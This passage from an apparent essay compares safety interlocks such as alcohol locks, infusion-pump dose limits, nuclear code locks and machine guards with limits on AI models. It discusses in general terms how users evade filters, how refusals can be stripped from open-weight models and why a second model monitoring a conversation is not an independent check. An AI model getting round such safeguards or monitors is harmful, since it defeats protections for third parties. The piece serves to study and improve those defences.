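Courts and licensing officials make some drink-drivers fit an alcohol interlock. The driver blows into a tube, and the engine will not start if there is too much alcohol on his breath. Many devices require another sample during the journey, so a sober friend can't get him around the check just by starting the car. In a randomised trial of 1,387 repeat offenders in Maryland, published by Kenneth Beck and colleagues in 1999, the interlock programme reduced the risk of another alcohol-related traffic offence in the first year by about 65 per cent.

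The benefit mostly depended on having the device installed. In a Cochrane review published in 2004, Charlene Willis and colleagues found no good evidence that the benefit lasted after the interlock was removed. A later Maryland trial by William Rauch and colleagues found some lasting reduction, so a few drivers may have changed their habits. Even while installed, an interlock restricts only the car it is fitted to, and the driver can borrow another.

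Hospitals have set both soft and hard dose limits on the pumps that deliver drugs into a vein. A nurse selects a drug from the pump's library and enters a dose, which the pump compares with the hospital's limits. If the dose is outside a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that she can override, but if it is outside a hard limit, she has to change the dose. On many pumps she can avoid both limits by skipping the library.

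Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues tested such pumps on heart-surgery patients in a trial published in 2005, with the warnings on in some periods and off in others. The warnings did not measurably reduce serious medication errors. Nurses had skipped the library for about a quarter of the infusions, which the researchers thought was part of the reason.

A simple calculation shows how much an override matters. If nurses skip the library for 25 per cent of wrong doses, as they did for infusions in general, and override 80 per cent of the warnings about the rest, the share of wrong doses that each kind of limit stops is

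soft limit: 0.75 × 0.20 = 15 per cent

hard limit: 0.75 × 1 = 75 per cent

The 80 per cent figure is only an example, since override rates vary between hospitals and drugs, and nurses presumably override harmless warnings more readily than serious ones. Hard limits can also block appropriate treatment, because some patients need an unusual dose. A hospital can reasonably set a soft limit near the normal range and a hard one at doses that no patient should receive. The same split would suit the emergency doctor's chatbot, with a soft limit on common medicines and a hard one on pathogens.

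A nuclear weapon should always work when the President orders its use and never work otherwise, and a failure of either kind could be catastrophic. A lock that helps with the second requirement can interfere with the first. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A weapon with this kind of lock will not arm until somebody enters the right code, and some later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. Commanders feared that the codes might not reach them in a war.

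Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, the lock was in place for years without restraining the crews. Britain reportedly relies on several officers having to act together to launch its submarine missiles, rather than on a code lock, because an attack might destroy the government that held the code.

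Some warheads reduce the conflict with sensors that prevent arming until they detect the acceleration of a real launch. An authorised launch meets this condition without any extra step, while a thief would find the acceleration very hard to imitate. A payment system that releases money only after the warehouse records a delivery works in a similar way. Honest invoices normally come with a delivery, so the check delays few of them, but the clerk who invented a supplier would also need an accomplice in the warehouse.

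### What changes when somebody wants the harm

A low failure rate in ordinary use is good evidence that accidents are rare, but poor evidence that a system resists misuse, because attackers search for gaps in its interlocks. The Yakima error occurred only when somebody pressed a button at the exact moment a counter reached zero, so the machines ran for thousands of hours before it appeared. An attacker who knew about the counter and could tell when it reached zero would have triggered the error every time.

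The guard surveys are a better comparison, because workers look for ways around a limit. But they want to get on with the job, and they often risk their own hands. A fraudster risks other people's money, so fear of injury does not hold him back. If people so often disable devices that protect them, we should expect anyone who wants to get past a limit that protects only strangers to try at least as hard.

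Making a limit less annoying can make a poisoner easier to find, though it will not dissuade him, because he wants the harm itself. Suppose 10,000 people a month get round a filter, and ten of them have harmful plans. If vetted accounts and better-aimed filters meant that nine-tenths of the honest people no longer needed to get round it, about 1,000 honest people and the same ten dangerous ones would remain. An investigator would then find one dangerous person in about every 100 cases instead of one in 1,000. Fewer honest people would also have a reason to develop and share jailbreaks.

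Of the methods used in safety engineering, independent backups apply best to AI misuse, provided that they depend on something the attacker doesn't control. The Therac-20's circuits monitored the beam itself, so no sequence of keystrokes could bypass them. A bank's cap on transactions and a DNA company's call to the customer's institution are also independent of what the attacker types. A second language model that reads the same conversation isn't an independent backup, because the attacker controls part of its input.

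Logging overrides deters people who can be identified and punished, such as nurses, employees and vetted researchers. It does little to deter an anonymous user with a stolen login, and nothing to deter someone running a model on their own computer.

AI limits are harder to inspect than machine guards. A factory inspector can see whether a guard is in place, although workers in the German study could have quickly restored about 90 per cent of the disabled devices before an inspection. An auditor can check a payment cap almost as easily by reading the settings and attempting a payment. A trained refusal is spread across billions of weights, so testers can only ask forbidden questions and see how the model responds.

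The largest difference between machine guards and a model's refusals is that a modified model can be copied. Disabling the guards on 1,000 machines, at 12 minutes each, would take 200 hours, and somebody would have to visit every machine. With an open-weight model, one person can strip the refusals once and any number of people can download the result. Engineers can often accept a guard that a few workers defeat, because the damage stays in a few workshops, but they can't count on the damage staying contained with a published model.

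Kletz's preference for leaving the hazard out still makes sense for AI, especially when adding the missing part requires someone else's cooperation. An agent with no connection to the bank cannot harm the company's account until an administrator connects it. Leaving knowledge of a subject out of a model is less secure, because whoever holds the weights can retrain it without asking anyone.

### Records that would test the comparison

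Poor records let the Therac-25 accidents continue. American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and a government study found that regulators heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The physicist at the Texas hospital said that the manufacturer, AECL, told him it knew of no other overdoses, but AECL had investigated one in Hamilton months before. After the second accident at the Texas hospital, the physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault.

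Leveson and Turner describe a better system at the US Air Force, which requires contractors building its space systems to give users an up-to-date record of safety failures, including those on earlier missions and similar systems. They suggest that requiring something similar from every manufacturer would reduce the competitive pressure to keep failures quiet. AI developers face the same pressure, and a shared duty to report failures might reduce it for them too.

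A useful report on AI misuse would record which limit should have stopped the act, and whether that limit was working, overridden, switched off or missing. It would also record who had changed the limit, how the offender got past it, what harm followed and how people found out. To compare the risks, investigators would also need the number of ordinary uses under each condition. In the German study, accidents had happened on 27 of the 202 machines, or at least 27 accidents had happened among them, but every machine had a disabled device. Without similar machines with working guards, nobody can calculate how much disabling the guards raised the risk.

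Developers could make the missing comparison when they change a limit. A provider that plans to give hospitals a looser filter could choose at random which ones get it first, then compare how often staff at hospitals with and without it turn to unrestricted models. If KANBrief's advice also applies to AI, staff with the looser filter should use unrestricted models less. DJI removed its flight blocks at different times in different countries, and airports record many of the drone intrusions, so a similar comparison may be possible there.

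Banks could test independent backups by counting the frauds they stopped after an AI system had helped to prepare them. A provider could test overrides by letting vetted users pass a soft limit if they gave a reason, and paying outsiders to check a random sample of the reasons. If 400 checks found two lies, the provider would estimate that about one override in 200 was dishonest, though with only two cases the true rate could easily be three times as high or much lower.

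With luck, the worst harms will never happen, so researchers have to study near misses instead. About 27 per cent of DGUV's respondents knew of a near accident, but no actual accident, that followed from a disabled safeguard. DGUV notes that such events usually attract little attention because nobody was hurt. A biological equivalent would be a dangerous DNA order that the screening software passed but an employee stopped after telephoning the customer. If companies reported every such order, researchers could see how often one check catches a dangerous order that another missed, before anyone has made the molecule.
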